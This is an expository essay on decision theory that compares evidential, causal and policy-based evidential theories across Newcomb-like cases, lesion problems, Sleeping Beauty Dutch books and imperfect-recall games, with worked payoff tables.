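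Suppose she would pay $100 to avoid the cleaning, and let D be the number of dollars whose loss would be as bad for her as losing her life. Judged before she looks, the policy of taking Right almost certainly costs her $100. The policy of taking Left has an expected cost of D/10²⁴ dollars, because she finds a bomb only if the predictor made a mistake. Left is the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁶. So under policy EDT, on any ordinary valuation of her life, she should take the box with the bomb in it. Under ordinary EDT and CDT, she should take Right.

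| What she has observed | Ordinary EDT | CDT | Policy EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The termite letter | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| The million in a transparent box | Take both | Take both | Leave the $1,000 |
| Tails, and Omega asking for $100 | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| The bomb in Left | Right | Right | Left |

The letter case is the only one of the four in which a standard theory agrees with policy EDT. Someone who wants to refuse the letter-writer can adopt CDT, which doesn't require them to pay Omega or burn. The letter case therefore supports policy EDT only for people who also want to take one box in Newcomb's original problem.

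Defenders reply that the Bomb case focuses on a person who almost certainly doesn't exist. Of a trillion trillion people who would take Left, about one sees a bomb, and the rest go home without any glitter on them. Nearly everyone who would take Right has to clean the living room. Defenders argue that someone who judges a policy by its results for everyone who has it should not reject it because of one terrible result. They add that anyone who saw such a bomb ought to suspect that she had misunderstood the situation or gone mad.

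The example stipulates what she believes, so the point about suspicion, though sensible advice, changes the example. The point about averages is correct and gives a good reason to *be* someone who would take Left. But the woman in front of the boxes knows that she is the one case in a trillion trillion, and taking Left now will not spare anyone any cleaning. If she never bound herself to take Left, it is hard to see what her death would achieve.

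### A theory of commitment?

Oesterheld recognises the difficulty. He is sympathetic to updateless reasoning but thinks it is "best justified via precommitment". On this view, one should follow the earlier policy because one did commit to it, when committing was a good bet. Someone who had bound herself to Left and then found the bomb would be unlucky, but she would have made no mistake. The same view gives someone who had made no such commitment no reason to take Left and, if she is an evidentialist, no reason to refuse the demand in a letter she has already received.

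A recent proposal goes further and suggests that defenders of functional decision theory and its relatives should call their work commitment theory, because it isn't decision theory. Everyone agrees that it is often worth binding oneself in advance, so, it argues, everyone should now make one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Commitment theorists would then try to work out what this commitment covers, while decision theorists could still say that taking Left is irrational. A person who had made the commitment would take Left because of something like loyalty to her past self.

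This proposal removes much of the disagreement, because Schwarz and other critics already accept that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally later. But it treats the general commitment as good by definition, whereas the value of a commitment depends on the situations one is likely to face, as Schwarz's story of the vengeful demon showed. It also assumes that people can bind themselves just by resolving to. People who resolve to get up early often do, but nobody knows whether someone would keep such a resolution on seeing a bomb. And the proposal doesn't say what a person should do if she never made the commitment, which is what the two sides originally disagreed about. Its proponent doubts that it ultimately succeeds, and suspects that any attempt to justify taking Left will have to fall back on metaphysics.

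### Before what?

Someone who judges policies from a standpoint "before" the evidence has to specify how early that standpoint is. The choice hardly matters in the letter case, since refusing is the better policy whether she starts from a 1 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of termites. But it is decisive in counterfactual mugging, because paying is worth −$100 from any standpoint that includes the result of the toss.

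Meacham considers using the first probabilities the agent ever had, but he finds this arbitrary, since it is unclear why her first opinions should count for more than her last. He prefers "ur-priors", the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also mentions the initial probabilities of an ideal person in her situation. In another version of the theory, she averages over what she now thinks her initial probabilities might have been.

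Judging from a standpoint without any evidence also causes trouble. One of Nesov's readers imagines a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Nesov answered that the policy should be to pay in exactly the situation he described, and others added that No-mega is hardly worth worrying about once Omega has appeared. But an agent who judges from before Omega appeared can't use that fact. If she was bound to meet one of the two, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega was below about 33 per cent, so her decision depends on that earlier chance even after she knows she has met Omega instead.

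Demski turns this into a general objection in *In defense of open minded UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory). Suppose an agent starts out thinking she is equally likely to live on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. She lives on Earth and meets Omega. If the lizards would have given her more than $4,950, her best policy is to refuse Omega, and no amount of experience of Earth will change this. An agent has to start with a broad range of hypotheses to learn anything, and a broad range will include some as far-fetched as Lizard World.

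A commenter objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem, since someone might avoid apples because she thinks a god will reward her after death. Demski answered that the problem is worse for an updateless agent, because she goes on giving weight to the lizards even after she has ruled them out. Another commenter suggested that for every world that rewards some behaviour there may be another that punishes it. Demski doubted that these would cancel exactly, but conceded that he had overstated how often the problem would arise.

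Demski also imagines Omega returning every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. By the original reasoning, the agent should pay every time for the rest of her life. Demski thinks she should at some point accept how the coin landed, and he explores rules under which an agent eventually acts on what she has learned. The drawback is that an agent who expects to start updating has a reason to commit in advance not to. But he points out that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would want to stay updateless. A commenter thinks an updateless evidential agent would not, because her choice now and her later self's choice may be evidence of different things. For example, someone who programs an AI today may be deciding much as other people would, while the AI, a thousand years later, may be deciding much as other AIs would.

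In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider an agent who overlooked a possibility when she chose her policy. Suppose she is playing Chicken against a driver who can predict her. He will swerve if he predicts that she will drive straight whatever he does, so driving straight seems the best policy. Then he drives straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. An open-minded agent asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the outset, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. She doesn't treat his driving straight as evidence that he is crazy.

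Suppose she gains $100 if only he swerves, loses $100 if only she does, and loses $10,000 in a crash. Driving straight on is the better policy if fewer than about 2 per cent of drivers are crazy. If she decides that her prior for crazy drivers should have been 5 per cent, she swerves. But a sane driver who foresees this can drive at her to make her think of crazy drivers. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always follow the best policy by the agent's improved prior and also protect her from this kind of exploitation. They would rather she follow the best policy and sometimes be exploited, because an agent who ignores everything she failed to think of may do far worse.

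Cole Wyeth (2025) spent a week talking with updateless decision theorists and reports, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, that he found no agreement about how far back an agent's commitments should reach. On the strongest view, an agent should keep every commitment she would have made before she existed, in case someone studied her design when deciding whether to create her. She would then have to choose her policy knowing nothing about the universe. Some versions also have her ignore mathematics she has learned since, so one early arithmetic mistake could leave her following a bad strategy forever. Dai himself writes, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, that he is no longer sure whether the theory is on the right track.

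Wyeth prefers that an agent choose her policy by EDT, using everything she knows when she chooses. This protects her from errors she has already corrected, though he warns that an agent who could rewrite herself from birth might fix her policy while she still knew almost nothing. If she waits until she knows more, she will pay in response to any blackmail letter that arrives before then.

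## Predictable losses that commitment may not prevent

An evidential agent who settles her policy early enough refuses to pay the letter-writer and bets on the Yankees, because her policy is no evidence of whether she has termites or which team will win. Critics have since built other cases in which evidential agents foreseeably lose, and in three of the best known, commitment works for the same reason. Commitment fails when adopting the policy is itself evidence of a bad outcome, as it may be if a gene both inclines people towards some habit and makes them ill.

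### Buying a box that is free

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells accepts the two-boxers' reply that one-boxers get rich only because they have better options. He therefore looks for a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities but evidential agents still end up poorer.

In his problem, a distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 cheque in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. The agent can buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. So far nobody has any reason to buy it. But once the box is full, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy it and sets a light accordingly:

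| | Cheque in the box | Invoice in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast that she will buy | On or off, by a coin toss | Off |
| Forecast that she will take it for free | On | On or off, by a coin toss |

She can look at the light before she decides, or pay $2,000 to decide without seeing it.

Suppose the predictor never errs, and she looks and sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor must have forecast this, and with that forecast the light comes on only if the box contains the cheque, so buying is worth $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is two thirds, so this is worth about $2,667. EDT therefore recommends buying. If the light is off, buying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, so EDT again recommends buying.

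An evidential agent can work all this out before she looks. She still has an even chance of the cheque, so looking and then buying is worth 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $7,000 = −$2,000. Paying to keep the light hidden and then taking the box for free is worth 0.5 × $4,000 − 0.5 × $6,000 = −$1,000, so she pays. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and makes an average of $1,000. If they both play once a month, the evidential agent falls behind by $2,000 a month on average. Wells shows that the result holds for a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. It fails below about 96.8 per cent, because an evidential agent would then take the box for free even after seeing the light.

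According to Weatherson, Ahmed replied in 2020 that the two agents don't face the same problem when they decide whether to look, because one expects to buy the box later and the other doesn't. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed. Weatherson answers that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs, since the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer a full one. If such a difference makes the comparison unfair, evidentialists can't use the argument from riches against CDT either.

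Causal agents also sometimes make a series of choices that they can see is worse than another. Schwarz discusses an example of Ahmed's in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. A transparent box is empty, and an opaque box contains $100 if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only the opaque box. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, the agent takes one box, bets that the forecast was right, and expects $125. The agent knows that, given what is in the box, taking both and betting the other way would have brought $175. Schwarz doesn't think this is a flaw, because the agent never controls both choices at once and, when making one, should treat the other like the act of a different person.

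An evidentialist can defend the $2,000 fee in the same way. She would buy the box if she saw the light, so it is sensible for her to pay not to see it. Weatherson notes that a causal agent who expected to convert to EDT in the meantime would pay too. But this doesn't justify buying the box. Once she has seen the light, she pays $3,000 for something she could have had for free, and she does so because buying it is good news about what is inside. If this is a mistake, it is the same one as paying the letter-writer.

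Wells considers an agent who can bind herself by writing her decisions on a card and watching from a soundproof cell while someone else carries them out. An evidential agent would write that she will look at the light and then take the box for free, and the card would be worth $2,000 to her. Wells denies that this excuses EDT, because causal agents without the card can't bind themselves either and still make money. Being unable to bind oneself therefore can't explain why evidential agents do worse.

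This is a good argument against the excuse, but it doesn't apply to policy EDT, which Wells does not discuss. Half the boxes contain a cheque whatever the agent's policy, so a policy is worth $1,000 minus $3,000 times the probability that she buys. The best policy is never to buy, and an agent who follows policy EDT can carry it out without a card.

### Giving away the coin

Weatherson's own example is a guessing game. A fair coin lands where only the chooser can see it, and she announces "Up" or "Down". A demon hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. The demon has already predicted her whole strategy, meaning what she would say after heads and what she would say after tails. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are:

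| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads she should say "Up". After tails, if she is someone who says "Up" regardless, the demon learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random, so she can expect 34. If she is someone who says "Down" after tails, the demon guesses correctly and she gets 44. EDT therefore recommends "Down" after tails. But this strategy also reveals the result to the demon when the coin lands heads, and she then gets 40 instead of an even chance of 400. She averages 42 over the two results, while someone who always says "Up" averages 127.

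Whether a causal agent does better than an evidential one depends on which causal theory she follows. After tails, each choice is better if the demon predicted it, and causal theorists disagree about such cases. Theories from Gallow, Barnett and others recommend "Up" because its payoffs across the two possible predictions add up to more. Arntzenius's theory agrees with EDT. Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco allow either choice, and for Joyce it depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to make each choice when she starts to deliberate. So the evidential agent loses 85 units a game relative to some causal agents but nothing relative to others.

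Gallow's theory succeeds partly by luck. If the prize of 400 were only 50, always saying "Up" would average 39.5, less than the evidential agent's 42. Gallow's theory would still recommend "Up" after tails, because the prize is available only after heads. Weatherson concludes that it means little if one theory's followers end up richer than another's in a particular game.

Someone choosing a whole strategy before the toss would choose to say "Up" whatever happened if the prize were 400, and to give the coin away if it were 50. Policy EDT therefore recommends the best strategy in both versions. An ordinary evidential agent would pay up to 85 units to bind herself before the toss. After seeing tails, she would refuse to bind herself even for free, because saying "Up" would then be worth ten units less to her.

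### Making bad news less informative

In Isaacs and Levinstein's rigged signal case, kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails, or release him unharmed if it lands heads. He first goes through two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes red or green. The light is red with 90 per cent probability if the coin landed tails, and 10 per cent if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to guarantee that the light will be red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory. He is certain that he always responds to red in the same way.

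If John is someone who refuses to pay, a red light means a 90 per cent chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, he may be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged, so red is weaker evidence of tails. How much weaker depends on the correct rule for self-locating belief. On some rules, red is no weaker as evidence, and EDT does not recommend paying.

Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this by making the light bright in one round and dim in the other, in an order John doesn't know, so that he never has the same experience twice. Under all the main rules, the chance of torture when he sees red light is then 86.7 per cent if he pays and 90 per cent if he doesn't, so EDT recommends paying.

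Payers and refusers alike suffer torture in half of all cases. A payer sees red 1.09 times on average, so at $1 each time he loses an average of $1.09. But if John is an evidential agent who would give up $1,000,000 to escape torture, he should be willing to pay up to about $17,000 each time he sees red, and at that price he would lose nearly $19,000 on average.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone who suffers from migraines and gets accurate warnings from a company the day before each one. For an extra fee, the company will also send her false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. Nobody should want this service, and EDT doesn't recommend buying it. But once she has received a warning, she would be glad to learn that she had already bought the service. Similarly, John pays now because doing so is evidence that he has already paid.

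An evidentialist can again reply that he should compare himself only with people who have the same evidence. Among people looking at a red light, the payers escape torture slightly more often. This reply seems weaker here than in the letter case, where the predictor decides who gets a letter, because John himself produces the extra red lights that make a red light less alarming.

If John could commit himself before the first round, he would commit to refusing, because the chance of torture is 50 per cent under either policy and he loses nothing by refusing. If he followed policy EDT, he would refuse even without a commitment. If he follows ordinary EDT, an offer to bind him after he has seen red comes too late, as the bank's offer did for the homeowner.

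### When the policy is bad news

An agent can't learn how a coin landed from her policy for responding to a light, but she may learn something about her health from a policy that a gene or a parasite helped to produce.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses a version of the smoking lesion problem in which a parasite makes people fond of cats and also causes unpleasant side effects. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is evidence of the parasite, so EDT recommends against it.

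Suppose, for example, that a gene is responsible, that a fifth of people carry it, and that every carrier will develop an illness as bad as losing $10,000. Everyone will meet a kitten, and petting it is worth $100. A policy of petting kittens is held by 80 per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of other people.

| In a group of 1,000 people | Policy of petting | Policy of not petting |
|---|---|---|
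| Carriers of the gene | 160 | 40 |
| Non-carriers | 160 | 640 |
| Chance of illness, given the policy | 50% | 5.9% |
| Value of the policy, judged evidentially | −$4,900 | −$588 |
| Value of the policy, judged causally | −$1,900 | −$2,000 |

The causal figures use a 20 per cent chance of illness for both policies, because neither policy affects who has the gene. Policy EDT uses the chance of illness given each policy and recommends not petting. It therefore repeats the mistake critics find in ordinary EDT, with a policy in place of an act. Judging from an earlier standpoint doesn't help, because the correlation with the gene exists before the agent has seen anything. Binding makes things worse, because an evidential agent should pay up to $4,312 to bind itself if people who bind themselves not to pet kittens are just as unlikely to carry the gene as other people who don't pet them.

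Everitt and colleagues show that considering whole policies can even introduce a new mistake. They add a doctor who will test for the parasite and remove it for a fee. An evidential agent who treats only her next act as evidence sees the doctor. They compare her with an agent who treats all her future acts as evidence, including how she would respond to a kitten she may never meet. That agent reflects that she wouldn't pet a kitten, concludes that she is probably healthy, and doesn't go. (Unlike policy EDT, their version re-evaluates the policy at each step, but the problem is the same.)

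Suppose that treatment in the gene example costs $1,000 and always prevents the illness. Policy EDT recommends declining treatment and leaving kittens alone, at an apparent cost of $588. If a thousand people chosen at random did this because their decision theory recommended it, 200 would still fall ill, and the average loss would be $2,000. Under CDT they would all get treatment and pet the kitten, for an average loss of $900. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal agent in their model has the same expectations whether she considers one act or a whole policy, because she learns nothing about a parasite from acts she imagines choosing freely.

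### The tickle defence and its price

Evidentialists can answer the gene example with Eells's tickle defence. Suppose the gene leads people to pet kittens by giving them a craving they can feel. Almost everyone who has the craving gives in to it, and the few exceptions have nothing to do with the gene. Of the 1,000 people, 320 have the craving, and half of these are carriers. Someone who feels the craving should put her chance of illness at 50 per cent, whether or not she pets the kitten. Someone who doesn't feel it should put the chance at 5.9 per cent, again whatever she does. Petting is $100 better in both cases, so EDT recommends it.

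Policy EDT can keep this defence even though it judges policies from before the agent notices the craving, because a policy can specify what to do with the craving and what to do without it. If the gene affects only who has the craving, and not how people respond to it, every such policy carries the same 20 per cent chance of illness, so the best policy is to pet the kitten in either case. The problem returns only if the gene influences the response itself in some way that the agent can't detect.

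It is hard to see how a gene could do this to someone who follows EDT. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, points out that what people who follow EDT or CDT do depends entirely on the theory and their beliefs. If the lesion affects who smokes without affecting either, some people must follow neither theory. The numbers in the table must then come partly from people who decide differently from the agent, and she can reasonably ask why those numbers should apply to her. If everyone followed EDT and left kittens alone, there would be no petters to compare her with.

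Demski tried to repair the example with robots that don't know their own values. Half of them gain 10 units of utility from smoking and the other half lose 1. A hunter has a list of the robots that like smoking and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. A destroyed robot loses 100 units. A robot's values determine what it does, but its model of the world leaves those values out and it can't look inside itself, so it can learn what it values only from what it does.

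Evidential robots that love smoking hardly ever smoke. If the other robots smoke by accident 1 per cent of the time, the smoke-lovers settle at about 1.5 per cent. At that rate, smoking raises a robot's estimate of the chance that it is a smoke-lover by ten percentage points, and the extra fear of the hunter exactly cancels the pleasure. Refraining doesn't save any of them from the hunter. Causal smoke-lovers smoke and are no worse off for it. Demski saw no earlier standpoint that would help the evidential robots, because they don't know what they value from any standpoint. He admits that this is a bad way to build an agent, and one of his readers argued that similar ignorance can also mislead a causal agent. The example shows that the tickle defence requires the agent to know her motives, and real people often don't know theirs.

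For agents who know themselves, Demski developed the tickle defence into a general argument that EDT agrees with CDT. Suppose an agent knows exactly what she normally does and departs from it only through rare random slips, so that any other act she considers would be a slip. If nothing else is correlated with her slips, a different act is evidence only of its own effects, and the two theories agree. She therefore pets the kitten. John also stops paying, provided his slips in one round are independent of his slips in the other, because refusing now would be no evidence about what he did before. This casts some doubt on Isaacs and Levinstein's claim that the tickle defence obviously can't help him, though they allow that requiring choices to be ratifiable would probably change EDT's verdict.

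The argument fails if the slips are correlated with something, as they are in the letter case with an infallible predictor. A gene might also act after the decision, by making the agent's hand stray towards the kitten. Petting the kitten by accident would then be evidence of the gene, and under EDT she should still not pet it.

This defence also has a serious drawback for evidentialists. If Newcomb's predictor ignores the agent's slips, slipping into two-boxing looks better to her than one-boxing, much as it did with the transparent boxes. Two-boxing is therefore the only choice she can be settled on, and it costs her almost the whole million. Someone who adopted EDT because it recommends one-boxing won't want to defend it against lesion cases in this way.

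### Causal policies and the choice of standpoint

A more obvious solution is to keep choosing policies in advance but evaluate them by their causal effects. In the gene example, this leads the agent to pet the kitten, which most people think is right. But the causal value of a policy depends on when one evaluates it, as with the predictor who reads the agent's DNA at birth.

Cooper and colleagues note that, with such a predictor, one could also imagine, from a standpoint before the agent's birth, changing her genes to make her a one-boxer. That would also change the forecast, so a causal agent would favour one box from that standpoint. They add that causal and evidential ex ante choice coincide when judged from a standpoint at which all the dependence is causal.

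The same reasoning applies to the gene that causes illness. If someone could choose only her genes, before birth, she would choose those of a person who leaves kittens alone, because she would then probably stay healthy.

| How one judges the policy | The predictor read her genes | The gene causes illness |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentially, from any early standpoint | One box | Don't pet |
| Causally, by changing her policy after birth | Both boxes | Pet |
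| Causally, by changing her genes before birth | One box | Don't pet |

Most people who like one-boxing would want to both take one box and pet the kitten, but no row of the table contains both. The two cases have the same structure, because in each a gene influences both the agent's choice and something she cares about. According to Cooper and colleagues, several philosophers have looked for a sense in which a decision influences the opaque box rather than merely being evidence about it, often so that they can recommend one box without going wrong in medical cases. Policy EDT has no such concept. An evidentialist can use the tickle defence to justify both taking one box and petting the kitten if the illness gene works through a craving that she can feel, while the predictor reads genes that affect how she reasons. If the illness gene also affects how she reasons, she should accept that leaving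 the kitten alone is as reasonable as leaving the $1,000.

### Measuring a theory by imposing it

All these comparisons depend on a measure of how well a decision theory performs. Sjölander complains that decision theorists rarely state one, and proposes judging theories as a legislator would who could impose one on a whole population, for example through education. The performance of a theory d is then E(U(d)), the average utility people would get if everyone followed d.

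He proves that CDT never does worse than EDT by this measure if people have correct beliefs about the averages that their theory uses, and if the theory affects their utility only through what they do. In the gene example, which fits these assumptions, imposing EDT would stop people petting kittens without making anyone healthier. He also proposes a "personal" theory that does better than CDT, but he assumes that its followers know exactly what each act would bring them.

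Newcomb's problem breaks the assumption about utility, because the predictor may respond to the theory as well as to the act. Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and Δ the increase in the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if people follow CDT instead of EDT. CDT then does better only if

Δ < x/z

With the usual prizes, this means an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about followers of either theory, Δ is 98 percentage points, and EDT does far better.

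Sjölander does not apply the measure to policy EDT or to the letter case, but the figures are easy to work out. The table assumes that predictors are right 99 per cent of the time in Newcomb's problem and the letter case, and always right in Wells's problem, even about people who have had a theory imposed on them. It also assumes that the illness has no treatment.

| Average result if everyone follows the theory | EDT | CDT | Policy EDT |
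|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| The letter case | −$10,980 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Wells's box | −$1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The kitten, if the gene affects the choice itself | −$2,000 | −$1,900 | −$2,000 |

Policy EDT does at least as well as both rivals except in the kitten case, where it costs people $100 each. But a convinced evidentialist has no reason to accept the measure, which scores a theory by what imposing it would cause. A homeowner holding the letter wants to know what to do about it, not what a legislator should have taught her. The measure also depends on timing, just as causal policy choice does. If the legislator teaches adults and the predictor has already read their genes, Δ is zero and CDT wins in Newcomb's problem too.

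One could design a theory that always recommends the act that would be best for the legislator to impose. It would recommend taking one box in the version in the table, refusing the letter-writer, taking Wells's box for free and petting the kitten. No theory could beat it by Sjölander's measure, but only because it is defined by that measure.

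## Copies, simulations and what the letter's reader should believe

When John saw a red light in his cell, he could not tell whether he was in the first round or the second. The reader of the termite letter may be in a similar position. If the predictor forecast her response by running a detailed simulation of her, a simulated copy of her has also read the letter, and she can't be sure that she isn't that copy. What she should believe about her house and the action EDT recommends then both depend on the correct rule for self-locating belief.

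### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers usually test these rules on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in the version that Adam Elga published in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday, and again on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails. She never remembers an earlier awakening, and she can't tell from the room what day it is. She knows all this in advance. How confident should she be, on waking, that the coin landed heads?

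Halfers answer one half because Beauty was certain to wake at least once, so waking doesn't rule out either result. Thirders answer one third because, over many repetitions of the experiment, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

Both rules can be stated generally. Let o be what the agent now observes, and n_w the number of times she observes it in world w. For worlds where she observes it at least once, halfing gives

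P(w | o) = P₀(w) / P₀(o occurs at least once)

while thirding gives

P(w | o) = P₀(w) · n_w / Σ_v P₀(v) · n_v

This form of halfing is called double halfing because Beauty still answers one half after learning that it is Monday. Other halfers would then raise their confidence in heads to two thirds.

### One bet, counted twice

Suppose a bookmaker offers Beauty the same bet each time she wakes. She wins 1 if the coin landed tails and loses 3 if it landed heads. On Sunday she can see that always accepting is a bad policy, because it wins 2 in total after tails and loses 3 after heads, for an average loss of 0.5.

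Beauty's choice on waking depends on both her rule for self-locating belief and her decision theory. A causal Beauty counts only the current bet, while an evidential Beauty reasons that if she accepts now, she also accepts on the other day, if there is one, so she counts a gain of 2 after tails.

| | Chance of tails | Gain she counts after tails | Value of accepting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
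| Halfing with EDT | 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | Refuse |
| Thirding with CDT | 2/3 | 1 | −1/3 | Refuse |
| Thirding with EDT | 2/3 | 2 | +1/3 | Accept |
| Halfing with CDT | 1/2 | 1 | −1 | Refuse |

The evidential thirder accepts the bet because she counts the second awakening twice, once in raising her credence in tails and again in doubling what she expects to win if the coin lands tails. She would accept even if heads cost her 3.99, as though the chance of heads were only one fifth.

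The causal halfer refuses this bet, but because she doesn't count the second awakening, she accepts other bets one at a time that together guarantee a loss. Hitchcock showed this in 2004 with such a set of bets, called a Dutch book. On Sunday the bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each awakening he sells her one that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A causal halfer thinks each bet is fair, but if she buys them all, she loses 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

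Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out in 2008 that an evidential halfer escapes. She expects to lose 20 after tails if she buys the bet on waking, and to win only 10 after heads, so she doesn't buy it. Rachael Briggs then proved in 2010 that evidential halfers and causal thirders are both safe from Dutch books in problems like Beauty's, provided that she has the same information every time she wakes. Let x_w be what a single bet pays in world w. An evidential halfer multiplies the payoff by the number of awakenings, and a causal thirder multiplies the probability by it, so both accept a bet when

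Σ_w P₀(w) · n_w · x_w > 0

For an evidential thirder, n_w² replaces n_w. She can lose money for certain if the bookmaker combines the illustrative bet with a Sunday bet that pays her 2.60 on heads and costs her 2.50 on tails. She accepts the Sunday bet because it is slightly better than fair, and the two bets together leave her 0.40 poorer after heads and 0.50 poorer after tails.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* begins with someone who likes EDT for decisions that don't involve self-locating belief. She also likes the Self-Indication Assumption, a general form of thirding, when there is nothing to decide. She gets very confused when a problem involves both a decision and self-locating belief.

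Policy EDT spares Beauty this confusion because halfers and thirders agree on Sunday that the chance of heads is one half. They therefore agree about which policy is best, and an agent who sticks to that policy never has to ask what day it is. Armstrong (2011) similarly argues that a few principles settle what Beauty should do once her decision problem is fully specified, which includes saying whether every bet counts. If the bookmaker settles each bet separately, Beauty should risk losing up to 2 on heads to win 1 on tails, as a thirder would. If he settles only one of them, she should risk no more than 1, as a halfer would, though she uses the same Sunday probabilities in both cases. To cover agents who aren't identical, Armstrong extends his method to what he calls anthropic decision theory. He defends it on practical grounds, because agents who follow it can make certain gains, and does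 not claim that it is the ideal theory.

### What the theorems guarantee

In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if she forgets something she once knew. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) present a general theorem that connects the best policy for such a player with the two safe combinations in Beauty's problem. They credit it to Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), who built on work by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997).

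Call a policy stable for an agent if she never wants to depart from it when she comes to act. To decide whether she wants to, a causal agent imagines departing from it just this once. An evidential agent imagines departing from it in the same way every time she makes the same observation. The theorem has two parts:

- The best policy ex ante is always stable under EDT with double halfing.
- Any policy that is stable under EDT with double halfing is also stable under CDT with thirding.

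Neither part holds in reverse, so an agent can see no reason to change a policy that isn't the best. A game from *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), retold here as a drive past three identical exits, shows how this happens to a causal agent. The driver gets 6 if she leaves at the third exit and nothing otherwise. At each exit, she can't remember whether she has passed any others. If she drives on with probability c every time, her expected payoff is 6c²(1 − c), which is highest at c = 2/3, where it equals 8/9.

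Suppose this is her policy and she reaches an exit. She always reaches the first exit, reaches the second with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 4/9. A thirder assigns probabilities 9/19, 6/19 and 4/19 to being at the first, second and third. Leaving now has an expected payoff of 4/19 × 6 = 24/19. If she drives on and then returns to her usual policy, her expected payoff is 4/3 from the first exit, 2 from the second and 0 from the third. Weighted by the same probabilities, these also come to 24/19. A causal thirder is therefore indifferent between leaving and driving on, so she is willing to randomize as the policy requires.

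But suppose her policy is to leave at every exit. Then she knows she is at the first one. If she drove on this once, she would leave at the second and still get nothing, so a causal agent sees no reason to change. An evidential agent considers driving on two thirds of the time at *every* exit, and changes her policy.

Evidential agents get stuck with a worse policy when improving it would require changing their responses to two different observations at once. In an example from the 2023 paper, a player chooses left, centre or right. If she chooses left, she forgets doing so and faces the same choice again. Later she chooses X or Y, without remembering how she got there. She gets 5 for choosing left, then right, then X, and 1 for choosing right immediately and then Y. Otherwise she gets nothing.

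A player who always goes right and chooses Y gets 1. Going left can only lose her money if she still chooses Y, and choosing X can only lose her money if she still goes right, so EDT with double halfing gives her no reason to change. But if she switched to X and also tossed a coin to choose between left and right, she would get 5 a quarter of the time, or 1.25 on average. Policy EDT finds this policy because it compares whole policies, but that takes more work. Tewolde and colleagues show that even deciding whether some policy reaches a given payoff is "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as such problems get larger, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

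### White rooms and black rooms

The theorem assumes that an evidential agent treats her choice as evidence only about occasions when she observes exactly the same thing. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) argues that this assumption is often unreasonable, and that without it the agent can lose money for certain whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

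In Conitzer's version, Beauty always wakes on both days. One coin toss decides whether her room is white or black on Monday. A second decides whether her room on Tuesday is grey or whichever of white and black it wasn't on Monday. As before, she forgets Monday by Tuesday.

On Sunday the bookmaker sells her a bet for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin lands grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another bet for 24 that pays 33 if the second coin landed opposite. He offers her nothing in a grey room.

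| | Second coin lands grey | Second coin lands opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bets on waking | −24, once | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Sunday's bet is worth 1 on average, so everyone accepts it. If Beauty then wakes in a white room, she can rule out one of the four equally likely results of the two tosses, the one that would have given her a black room and then a grey one. The other three each contain exactly one white awakening, so halfers and thirders agree that the chance of "opposite" is 2/3. A causal Beauty values the new bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses it. An evidential Beauty reasons that her situation would be the same in a black room, so if she accepts now, she presumably accepts there too. She therefore values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She accepts it in the white room and in any black room, and loses 2 in total however the coins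 land.

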